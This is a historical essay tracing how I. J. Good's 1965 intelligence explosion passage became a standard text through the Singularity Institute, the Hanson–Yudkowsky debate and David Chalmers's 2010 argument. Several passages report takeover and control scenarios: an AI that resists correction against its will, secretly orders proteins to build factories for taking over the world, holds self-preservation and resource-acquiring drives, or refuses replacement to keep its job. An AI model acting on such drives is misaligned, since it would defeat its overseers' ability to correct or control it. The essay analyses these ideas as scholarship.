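# How David Chalmers and the Singularity Institute made I. J. Good's intelligence explosion passage a standard text, 2008 to 2013

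## Good's 1965 passage and the argument it contains

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing, or becoming, better machines. The British statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009) set out the idea in three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes every human at all intellectual work. He reasoned that such a machine could design still better machines, and that human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

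In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers quoted Good's passage on the first page of *The Singularity*, a long paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers, then at the Australian National University, was best known for his work on consciousness. An invitation to the Singularity Institute's 2009 conference had prompted him to write the paper. The Institute, a small American nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, was founded in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Between 2008 and 2013 Chalmers and the Institute helped to make the passage a common starting point for academic argument about superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of the most intelligent human. It is harder to establish how much of the passage's later standing is due to them.

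The word "singularity" in Chalmers's title has several meanings. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced it in 1983, eighteen years after Good's paper. Its loosest meaning is any run of ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, and its strictest is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers reaches the strict version by adding a "speed explosion" to Good's idea. Suppose AI designers double processor speed every two years of their own working time, and then run on the faster processors themselves. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out the infinity. He reserves "singularity" for a middle meaning, an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, with or without the speed explosion.

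### The paper around the passage

Good came to machine intelligence through code-breaking. He joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, in May 1941, just after finishing a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he was the main statistician under Alan Turing, who later wrote a famous paper on whether a computer could think. In an interview partly reproduced in MacTutor's *Irving John Good*, Good recalled that he and Turing used to discuss machine intelligence and automatic chess. After the war he lectured at Manchester, where he worked on an early computer, and then spent eleven years at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. By 1965 he had a research fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory.

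Good's paper was published in 1965, but he finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. He drew it from talks he gave in October 1962, at a conference on "biocommunications" in Los Angeles, and in January 1963, at a meeting of electrical engineers. It appeared in a technical annual, *Advances in Computers*. dblp's contents list for Volume 6 places it on pages 31 to 88, between a survey of information retrieval and an article on digital training devices.

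The paper's opening sentence may surprise readers who know only the three-sentence passage: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good offered little support for this claim. A few pages later he wrote that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the problems made by "microbes and men" as well as the new ones it would bring. But he clearly wanted the machine built soon, and in his conclusions he put the chance of its arrival within the twentieth century at better than even.

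Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be very expensive, so he had to justify the expense. His passage opens a section of about four pages on the value of such machines. He based his unit of value, the keynes, on another writer's estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. An ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, although Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do harm on that scale instead. He raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant, and he wondered whether a machine could feel pain and whether people ought to dismantle an ultraintelligent one once it was obsolete. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a millikeynes, or 100 million pounds, in funding.

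Most of the remaining fifty pages concern brains, neural networks and meaning. Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network with many parts working at once, and he suggested that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons. People would teach it much as they teach a child, by reward and punishment and then by talking to it. To explain how such a network could hold ideas, he modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a thought corresponds to a large group of neurons, called a cell assembly, that fire together. Good added smaller groups, called subassemblies, that remain active for some seconds after the assembly has stopped, and he used them to account for recall and the span of attention.

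Good argued that a machine with limited resources would have to store meanings, as a brain does, and that its designers would therefore have to care about semantics. Suppose, he wrote, that there are a hundred ways to state each proposition, and that a brain stores every statement separately. Each association between two propositions would then require 100 × 100, or 10,000, associations between statements. A brain that stores the meaning and forgets the wording saves a factor of 100 on the propositions and 10,000 on the associations between them. Good had presented this thesis to the engineers in January 1963, and he spent far more of the paper on it than on the intelligence explosion.

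### The steps

Good's passage is short enough to take apart completely. With one unstated step supplied (the third), it runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at designing machines.
4. So it "could design even better machines".
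5. An intelligence explosion follows, and human intelligence is left far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Steps 1 to 3 are safe because step 1 is a very demanding definition that includes superiority at designing machines. A machine that beat every human at mathematics, chess and writing sonnets, but designed machines no better than a good engineer, would not count as ultraintelligent.

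Step 4 requires more than Good wrote down. A machine that is better than humans at design can produce something better than any human can, but not necessarily something better than itself. Chalmers fills this gap in his introduction by arguing that if humans designed the first such machine, then it is one of the things humans can design, and a designer that can beat the best human design can beat that machine. The same reasoning applies to the second machine, which the first designed, and to each later one. The repair is good, but it depends on a reading of "design" that fits a little awkwardly with the rest of Good's paper. Good expected the first machine to gain much of its ability from teaching, and its makers to find the right settings by successive approximation, using experiments as well as theory, so even a better designer may have to wait for experimental results.

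At step 5 Good moved from what the machine *could* do to what *would* "unquestionably" happen, and most of the later dispute concerns that move. For an explosion, each machine has to improve on the last by a worthwhile amount. Improvement alone is not enough, because if every gain were half the size of the one before, machines would get better forever but the total gain would never reach twice the first. Good did not discuss the size of the gains or the time between them in the passage. The machines must also do the designing, which takes materials, permission and some motive. Good discussed only motive, through a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still "improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

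In step 6, Good claimed that people would no longer need to invent things after the first ultraintelligent machine, though they could continue to. He was trying to justify an enormous expense, so this was the natural point to finish on. The final condition, that the machine be docile, applies only to this step. On his argument, a machine that was not docile would still lead to better machines and the explosion, but humans would have no assurance that they could stop inventing. The condition is also odd. Good required the machine to be willing to tell people how to control it, rather than requiring them to know this before they switch it on, so they must already have a cooperative machine before they learn how to keep it cooperative. He left the condition out when he repeated the "last invention" claim in his conclusions, as many who quote him have done since.

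### Where the argument starts

Good's argument is conditional. He describes what would follow if an ultraintelligent machine existed, but nothing in the three sentences shows that anyone will build one. He also assumes that this machine is already far more capable than the cleverest human, and the explosion he describes starts from there. He did not argue in the passage that a machine slightly better than its makers would make itself far superior to them, though many people now have that version in mind when they cite him.

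Two paragraphs later, Good briefly addressed the step from human-level to ultraintelligent machines, in answer to a joke. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary intellectual abilities would be a waste of money. But if engineers could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost".

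This guess about price fills part of the gap, but Good gives no argument for it, and it depends on an optimistic view of how intelligence grows with the size of a machine. It is also a guess about what human engineers could do with twice the budget, since people buy a bigger machine instead of having the machine of ordinary ability design its successor. Good therefore had two separate mechanisms. Humans scale up machines to reach ultraintelligence, and machines do the designing from then on. Only the second mechanism is in the passage.

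### Earlier versions

Good cited three of his own earlier writings, from 1951, 1959 and 1962, beside the words "left far behind". Each contains part of the argument, and the process begins from a different machine in each.

The earliest is Good's review of Douglas Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, which appeared in a statistical journal among its *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (1951). Hartree had kept an open mind on whether machines would ever think for themselves. Good thought that a machine would probably become superior to a man once it "could do its own programming", and that it might then serve as a modern oracle. He did not yet describe a chain of successor machines, and he added that such speculation would not have suited Hartree's matter-of-fact book.

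The chain appears in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a research report based on a lecture Good gave at IBM in December 1958. Nearly all of the report concerns the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and the structure of the brain. In the last two paragraphs, Good supposed that someone had designed a machine that was "good enough", perhaps for 100 million dollars, and set it to design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would have to work. He thought the outcome might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled matters, and that the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings".

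The 1959 statement of the danger is starker than the final condition of the 1965 passage, and its remedy is for the builders to choose the machine's aim. In the 1965 passage, they instead hope the machine will be docile and ask it for instructions.

Good also worried in 1959 about the pace of change. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it came near a "critical size", a phrase that recalls nuclear chain reactions. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many excellent ones. This was part of why he valued studying intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. His call for "early construction" a few years later is in some tension with this view but compatible with it, since one can want to start soon and still prefer a gradual arrival.

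The fullest of the three is Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), a short essay for a collection called *The Scientist Speculates*. Here he described how machines might reach human-level intelligence, which the 1965 passage omits. He thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably match a human baby, and spending a small percentage more would get them to "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. So machines begin designing better machines at about the top of the human range, well below the ultraintelligent machine as Good later defined it.

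In 1962, Good predicted an "explosive development" in science, and in a note he defined "explosive" as far faster than anything that had yet occurred in any science. That is the closest he came in these texts to defining the metaphor. The phrase "intelligence explosion" appears in the 1965 paper but in none of the three earlier ones.

The 1962 essay already describes a machine that improves itself instead of designing a successor. Good wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to be replaced, but that people could get round this by letting it improve itself, "for example, by becoming larger". He was thinking of added hardware, as he still was in 1965 when he wrote of new equipment. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if the Americans and the Russians each built one, the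 two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

Good was also more willing in 1962 to say how he might be wrong. He wrote that there could be a ceiling on machine intelligence, in which case the main hope of rapid progress would lie with specially bred human geniuses, but he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. One of the book's editors was less sure and added a bracketed note at the end of the essay, saying that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway on them. The editor's example, psychical research, has dated badly, but the objection does not depend on it, because progress on a problem may be limited by something other than the intelligence of whoever is working on it.

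Good's predicted dates became vaguer between 1959 and 1965. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In the 1965 paper he named only the century.

In 1959 Good asserted that a good enough machine would set off an explosion, but he left "good enough" undefined. In the famous 1965 wording he derived the machine's skill at design from a definition, which makes the passage look much more like a proof. But the definition required a machine so capable that how to reach that level became a separate question, which he had discussed at more length in 1962.

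### Reception before 2008

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that Good had been an eminent academic but that his article was "largely unappreciated at the time". He gave no citation counts to support this. He said later discussion took place mostly outside universities, in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. He listed a few academic exceptions, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put other scholars off. Good complained in 1965 that people seldom made the point outside science fiction, and Chalmers traced similar scenarios back to a 1932 story by John Campbell.

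Good was not obscure, however. In the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Arthur C. Clarke named him and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky to explain how engineers had produced the mind of the computer HAL. In the lines that the IEEE Computer Society reprints, Clarke credits the two men with showing how neural networks could be grown automatically. He had taken up the subject of most of Good's paper, but he does not mention an intelligence explosion in those lines.

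The passage was circulating well before Chalmers or the Institute took it up. Vinge quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) as a sign that some people in the 1960s had recognised what superhuman intelligence would imply. That essay did much to spread the word "singularity". In April 2009, the month Good died and a year before Chalmers's paper appeared, MacTutor, a history of mathematics site at the University of St Andrews, updated its biography of Good, and the authors chose this passage to represent the 1965 article.

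## The Singularity Institute's version and its Summit talks, 2007 to 2009

From 2006 the Singularity Institute held a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit. About 600 people attended the second, in San Francisco in September 2007, according to Bailey's report for the magazine *Reason*, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007). Many of the speakers were trying to build AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who had cofounded the Institute, said in his talk that there were three main schools of thought about the singularity, and he named Good as the modern initiator of one of them.

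Yudkowsky (2007) then wrote up the division in a short essay for the Institute's blog, *Three Major Singularity Schools*, which MIRI (2007) dates to 30 September. The essay gave each school a core claim, a strong claim and a list of advocates.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people's intuitions suggest. | Change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
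| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs at the speed of transistors until it reaches physical limits. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

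Yudkowsky thought that the core claims supported one another but that the strong claims tended to conflict. For example, if someone extended today's curve of computer speed to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, the event horizon school would object that nobody can foresee what such an AI will do. The intelligence explosion school would object that progress will be much faster than the curve.

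An exchange at the 2007 Summit shows why the distinction was worth making. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, pointed out that world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year over the past century, with no sign of acceleration. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of accelerating change, replied that he was mostly talking about information technology, and that output figures miss how much better products have become. Norvig's figures are a problem for anyone who extrapolates from past acceleration, but they have little bearing on Good's argument, which doesn't depend on past growth.

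Good fits the third school less neatly than the table suggests. Yudkowsky illustrated the school's core claim with people who have brain-computer interfaces and use their improved minds to design better interfaces. The designers in that example are people rather than machines, so the core claim is broader than Good's. The strong claim is more specific than Good's passage, which gives no threshold for the number of further improvements and no speed. Yudkowsky did not say which claim he was crediting to Good.

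Yudkowsky's essay listed only two members of the intelligence explosion school, Yudkowsky himself and Good, the statistician who had described the idea in 1965. Later summaries left Yudkowsky out. The LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity* entry names only Good for the intelligence explosion, and so does Chalmers in a footnote to his 2010 paper, where he calls the three-school taxonomy useful.

### An AI that rewrites its own code

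In a five-minute talk for a small conference in 2007, Yudkowsky credited Good with pointing out the feedback cycle in the 1960s. He then said the "purest case" of an intelligence explosion would be an AI rewriting its own source code. This was his addition, since the machine in Good's passage designs other machines.

Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. Good's paper was therefore in the references of an academic book two years before Chalmers's article. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that there were "no existing major works to cite" on the catastrophic risks of AI. He cited Good only for the mechanism and the name "intelligence explosion". Good had given a warning in 1959, but it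 was in a research report that probably few people had read.

The mechanism is recursive self-improvement. In the chapter, Yudkowsky described an AI that gets better at many things, including writing the parts of an AI that do the thinking. It can therefore rewrite those parts of itself, which makes it better at the next rewrite.

Yudkowsky gave more detail in 2008 blog posts, which the Institute later collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In his example, someone asks an AI for a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. The task resembles ordinary programming, such as writing a chess program, except that if the AI uses X for its own memory, it can install the new algorithm in itself. It then starts every later task with a better memory, including the next task of this kind.

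He thought that nothing in history had worked this way. Organisms almost never improve the natural selection that improves them, though he counted sexual reproduction as one of the rare exceptions. People improve science and technology, but with brains much like those of the first farmers. In both cases, whatever makes the improvements is on what he called a protected level, which the improvements do not reach. An AI that could rewrite all its own code would have no protected level.

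Yudkowsky used a bond to show how feeding output back into the input changes the shape of a growth curve. If a bond pays 10 dollars a year and the owner spends the interest, the owner's total receipts grow in a straight line, from 10 dollars to 20 to 30. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the returns compound. The equation *y* = *mt*, where *y* is the total return, *t* is time and *m* is a constant, becomes *dy/dt* = *my*, whose solution is the exponential *y* = *e*ᵐᵗ. He did not think that equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI, but he argued that the change in shape makes the curve of past progress a bad guide.

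The feedback can also stop early. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on its own code, but it gains perhaps 50 per cent in speed the first time and nothing after that. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to itself and then stalled.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky explained the difference between stalling and exploding by comparing an AI's self-improvements to fissions in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. The team added uranium and graphite slowly and steadily, but the outcome depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission triggers. If *k* is 0.9994, the reaction dies out, and if it is 1.0006, the reaction keeps growing by itself. Yudkowsky argued that a small, gradual change in an AI's ability could likewise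 produce a huge leap, if it took the AI past the point where each self-improvement triggers, on average, more than one other.

If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,667 in total, counting itself, and then the process ends. If *k* is 1.0006, the process never ends, but the number of improvements per round takes about 1,155 rounds to double. Whether that amounts to an explosion depends on how long a round lasts. In a reactor, a round lasts a tiny fraction of a second. Yudkowsky expected short rounds in AI because computers are fast. He told the 2007 Summit that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. That figure includes only thinking time, so a round would take longer if the AI had to wait for the results of experiments.

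Yudkowsky's argument differs from Good's at almost every step. Good began with an ultraintelligent machine, while Yudkowsky began with a much weaker AI that human programmers improve until it can make improvements to itself that lead to others. Yudkowsky therefore covered the stages before ultraintelligence, which Good's passage leaves out.

Good could deduce from his definition of the machine that it would be skilled at design. Yudkowsky had no such definition, so his argument required the particular AI to understand its own code well enough to improve it. He accepted that a weak AI would make no progress, and compared it to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain.

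Good's passage next moves from a machine that designs better than humans to a machine that can design something better than itself, a step that Chalmers had to repair. Yudkowsky's version doesn't need this repair, because an AI that improves its own code has already produced something better than itself. It remains open whether the AI can keep doing so, which is the question about *k*.

Good's version also depends more on the outside world, because someone has to pay for each machine, build it and switch it on. An AI that rewrites its own code needs no new equipment as long as it can find improvements in software, and it doesn't have to design a successor that will replace it. Good had also allowed for a self-improving machine, but he pictured it adding equipment. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky thought that the process would either stall or run away,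 and gave reasons for expecting it to run away once the AI was good enough.

The last difference concerns control, which Good's final condition had left to a docile machine. Yudkowsky argued in the chapter that programmers probably could not correct a superhuman AI against its will, so they would have to get its goals right in advance. On an undated page of his website, he argued that a mind able to modify itself precisely would tend to keep its motives, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not want people to die. These arguments are closer to Good's 1959 advice to give machines the aim of serving human beings than to his final condition of 1965.

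On the same page, Yudkowsky wrote that Good had coined "intelligence explosion" for the idea that a sufficiently smart AI could "rewrite itself". This is wrong, though not badly wrong. Good did write in 1951 of a machine doing its own programming, and Stafforini's *recursive self-improvement* lists that remark under its title heading. But when Good coined the phrase in 1965, he used it for machines that design machines. Anyone who learned of Good from this page would have credited him with Yudkowsky's mechanism.

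### The debate with Robin Hanson

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, shared a blog with Yudkowsky, and the two argued there about what Yudkowsky called a fast, local takeoff, or "AI go FOOM", first in June 2008 and then at length in November and December. By "fast" Yudkowsky meant weeks or hours, and by "local" he meant that one AI would pull far ahead of everything else in the world instead of rising along with a whole economy of AIs and people. He remarked that most critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Hanson also expected rapid growth. Yudkowsky took him to be predicting that the economy would double every month after the next great innovation, whatever that was.

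Hanson opened the November exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. The company plans to keep its improvements to itself, repeat the process until its costs are far below everyone else's, and then suddenly take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build a set of tools that would quickly improve one another. In 1968 his team showed an audience of a thousand people the first computer mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. It is hard to think of a group with a better head start, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software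 would have saved them, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He could think of small teams that had suddenly gained great power, but none that had done it by building tools that improved one another. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should do any better.

Yudkowsky's answer was recursivity, his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought that recursivity and the way early wins make later ones easier together explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped his staff make better tools but did not change their brains. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff for a similar reason. He argued that the first burst of improvements could not spread through human brains, because nobody could modify those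 until a superintelligent AI existed. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and did not see why AIs should build on their early wins any better than human teams do.

Hanson also argued from economic history. By his count, only three bursts of mutual improvement had been large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In the distant past a winner could take everything, and the ancestors of all present life seem to have eliminated every rival form. Farming and industry gave their pioneers a much smaller lead. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily between competitors, partly because they shared more standards. If he was right, the gains from the next great innovation should also spread. He thought that minds, like cities, have so many interdependent parts that they improve best a little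 at a time.

The sharpest exchange came in June, over Yudkowsky's claim that a few changes, such as sex and science, had altered the process of improvement itself, and that everything went faster after each of them. Hanson treated this as a prediction and tested it. He thought that perhaps two of the five main events in the fossil record between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago fitted. In human history, farming and industry had raised growth rates by about as much as the arrival of humans had, whereas Yudkowsky's theory implied that the arrival of humans should have raised them far more. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming but could hardly have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for crops. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was overinterpreting him, and that it had not occurred to him to count farming as a major innovation. Hanson asked why anyone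 should worry that the next such change would cause a speed-up if the earlier ones had not. The chapter in the published book ends with that question.

By December, Yudkowsky was arguing that the past could not settle the matter, because no earlier process contained this kind of feedback. Hanson commented that growth had opened new channels for further growth before, so the question was how similar those cases were to an AI that changes its own design. Yudkowsky replied that extrapolating from the old trends was like extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere. This argument protects his theory from Hanson's test, but it also removes most of the support he had drawn from history in June.

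Yudkowsky kept one historical argument. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, yet the later stages of human evolution did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. He inferred that evolution, a blind process applying constant pressure, had met no diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. This is decent evidence that there is no barrier just below the human level, but much weaker evidence about what lies above it, or about how soon an AI would run out of improvements to find in its own code. Yudkowsky conceded that design by an intelligence might meet diminishing returns where evolution had not, although he thought this a small loophole.

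Yudkowsky was less convincing when he said that a self-improving AI had to "flatline or blow up", with only an "extremely narrow" keyhole in between, because his equations do not imply this. If the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of what the AI has already gained (*dy/dt* = √*y*), the total grows roughly as the square of time, without stalling or running away. Any other power between zero and one also gives intermediate growth. His better point was that there is no particular reason why a process running on transistors should advance at a speed that suits human beings.

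In June, Hanson also objected that the mere ability to change one's own workings does not bring the wisdom to change them usefully. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's AI, which might have full access to its code but not know how to improve it. By definition, Good's ultraintelligent machine does not have this problem, but only because Good started from a machine that is much harder to build.

An exchange about manufacturing shows how far apart the two men were. Hanson remarked that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it will be for an AI to secretly build the equipment it needs to take over the world. Yudkowsky said that it could order custom proteins from a laboratory and use them to start building its own molecular factories. Hanson thought that this "might take more than a few mail-order proteins", and he was struck by how much intelligence Yudkowsky assumed in a week-old box that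 had so far done nothing else in the world. Hanson's argument from shared improvement depends on an AI having to buy, sell and borrow ideas like everyone else, and an AI that clever after a week would have little need of the rest of the economy. His doubts about "local" were therefore partly doubts about how far one AI could get by itself.

Yudkowsky hardly relied on Good for his argument here. In his post of 1 December 2008, he worked through the feedback loop in his own terms and used Good's name for the result near the end. The book also doesn't reliably show how often either man used Good's phrase in 2008. It prints Yudkowsky's June post as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", but the link to the original has "optimization and the singularity". The Institute seems to have changed the wording when it republished the debate in 2013.

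### Chalmers's talks

In Bailey's report of the 2007 Summit, only Yudkowsky brings up Good. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued there that self-improving AI systems would act as highly rational economic agents with drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity, and that their pursuit of resources could make them dangerous competitors. James Hughes, a bioethicist and futurist, described how machine minds could evolve, without a designer, from primitive AIs already on the internet. In the abstract of his talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) called greater-than-human machine minds "very likely" within fifty years.

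The fourth Summit opened in New York on 3 October 2009. In *Singing the Singularity*, Treder (2009) listed Kurzweil, Hanson and Yudkowsky among the speakers and quoted the organisers' description of the singularity as an "event horizon", which is Vinge's idea. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had complained on the Institute's blog about people who mixed the three schools together, but the Institute was still advertising its main public event with the second school's definition.

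Chalmers spoke at this Summit. He recalls that the ideas had interested him as a student and that he first heard the word "singularity" used explicitly in 1997, so the Institute did not introduce him to the subject. He could have found Good's passage in Vinge's 1993 essay, which he cites, as easily as through the Institute. But he says the invitation spurred him to think further, and his acknowledgements suggest that the contact continued. He thanks Michael Vassar, then the Institute's president, for comments on the paper, as well as Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate.

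After New York, Chalmers took the subject to academic audiences. He lists talks and discussions at West Point, the City University of New York, New York University, Delhi, the Australian National University, Tucson, Oxford and the University of New South Wales. The Oxford lecture, on 10 May 2010, had the same title as the paper. Its sponsors were the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics and the Future of Humanity Institute, the research centre that Bostrom directed.

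Chalmers equates the technological singularity with "I.J. Good's 'intelligence explosion'" in the first sentence of the abstract for his Oxford talk, and defines it as the rapid transition from greater-than-human AI to superintelligence. Seven months before the talk, the Institute had advertised an event horizon. Chalmers also changed the starting point of the explosion from Good's ultraintelligent machine to one that need be only slightly more intelligent than the cleverest human.

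## Chalmers's formal argument of 2010

In a footnote to his paper, Chalmers wrote that others had already discussed its main themes many times, mostly outside universities. He wanted to explore and perhaps strengthen the foundations of these ideas, and to get philosophers and scientists to notice them. He defined "singularity" by the mechanism in Good's passage, so he claimed little originality for the idea itself. His contribution was to turn it into an argument with numbered premises. Anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to pick a premise to deny, and others could judge the consequences of denying it.

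The argument fills about a third of the paper's 59 pages. The rest deals mainly with how to give AI systems good values, how to confine them to virtual worlds, and whether a person could survive being uploaded to a computer.

### The premises

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

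1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).
4. So before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute must be about the premises or the two qualifications, which concern time and defeaters.

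Chalmers cautiously defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge had predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and in 1996 Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later disowned. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He thought the main bottleneck was software. Nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he considered steady hardware improvements a poor guide to dates.

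Because Chalmers's argument allows for long periods, it avoids most of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson, in which "fast" meant weeks or hours. Someone who expects the step from AI+ to AI++ to take thirty years can accept the whole argument. So can someone who, like Hanson, expects many AIs and people to advance together, because the premises don't require one AI to pull ahead of the rest.

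The other qualification, "absent defeaters", had already drawn criticism. In November 2009 the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers speak at the City University of New York, and the next day he attacked the talk on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009). By his account, the argument already had three steps, from AI to AI+ to AI++, each to come "soon", absent defeaters. When someone asked what a defeater was, Chalmers reportedly answered that it was more or less anything people or nature could put in the way. Pigliucci objected that the argument then amounted to saying that something is true unless something proves it isn't.

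Pigliucci's account is hostile and makes fun of Chalmers's haircut, and a reader who linked to a recording disputed his complaint that Chalmers had never defined AI+ and AI++. But the objection is a good one if he reported the answer correctly, and Chalmers's paper contains a reply to it. Chalmers defines a defeater there as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He adds that defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity would make the conclusion "near-trivial".

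The narrower definition does not count inability as a defeater, so if people built AI and then tried hard, in good conditions, to build AI+ but couldn't, the extension premise would be false. Chalmers assumes that those who have the capacity to do something will do it if they are motivated enough and their circumstances are reasonably good. He therefore recognises two kinds of defeater: motivational ones, such as a decision to stop research, and situational ones, such as a nuclear war.

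Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could count as either a bad situation or a lack of capacity, and says that this ambiguity won't matter much for his purposes. But it does affect how informative his conclusion is. If a machine can't produce a better successor without ten years of experiments and a new chip factory, one reader may call that a defeater and keep the amplification premise, while another may say that the premise is false.

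### Getting to AI and AI+

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that the emulation would be AI. By emulation he means a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. He calls the brain a machine because every organ of the body appears to be a complex system of parts that obey laws, and he sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception.

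Several well-known philosophers and scientists had argued that no computer could do what a brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thought that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers's argument doesn't require the AI to be a computer. He replies that a brain that relied on such quantum processes would still be a mechanical system, and that engineers might build a device that uses the same processes.

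Others, including John Searle, had argued that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers avoided this objection by stipulating that intelligence, for the purposes of the argument, was a matter of behaviour alone. A system with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The stipulation is striking from a philosopher best known for insisting that consciousness is a problem of its own, and it makes the argument much easier to defend. It is still possible that something nonphysical in the mind acts on the brain and that nobody can copy it. Chalmers saw little evidence for this but did not regard the question as settled.

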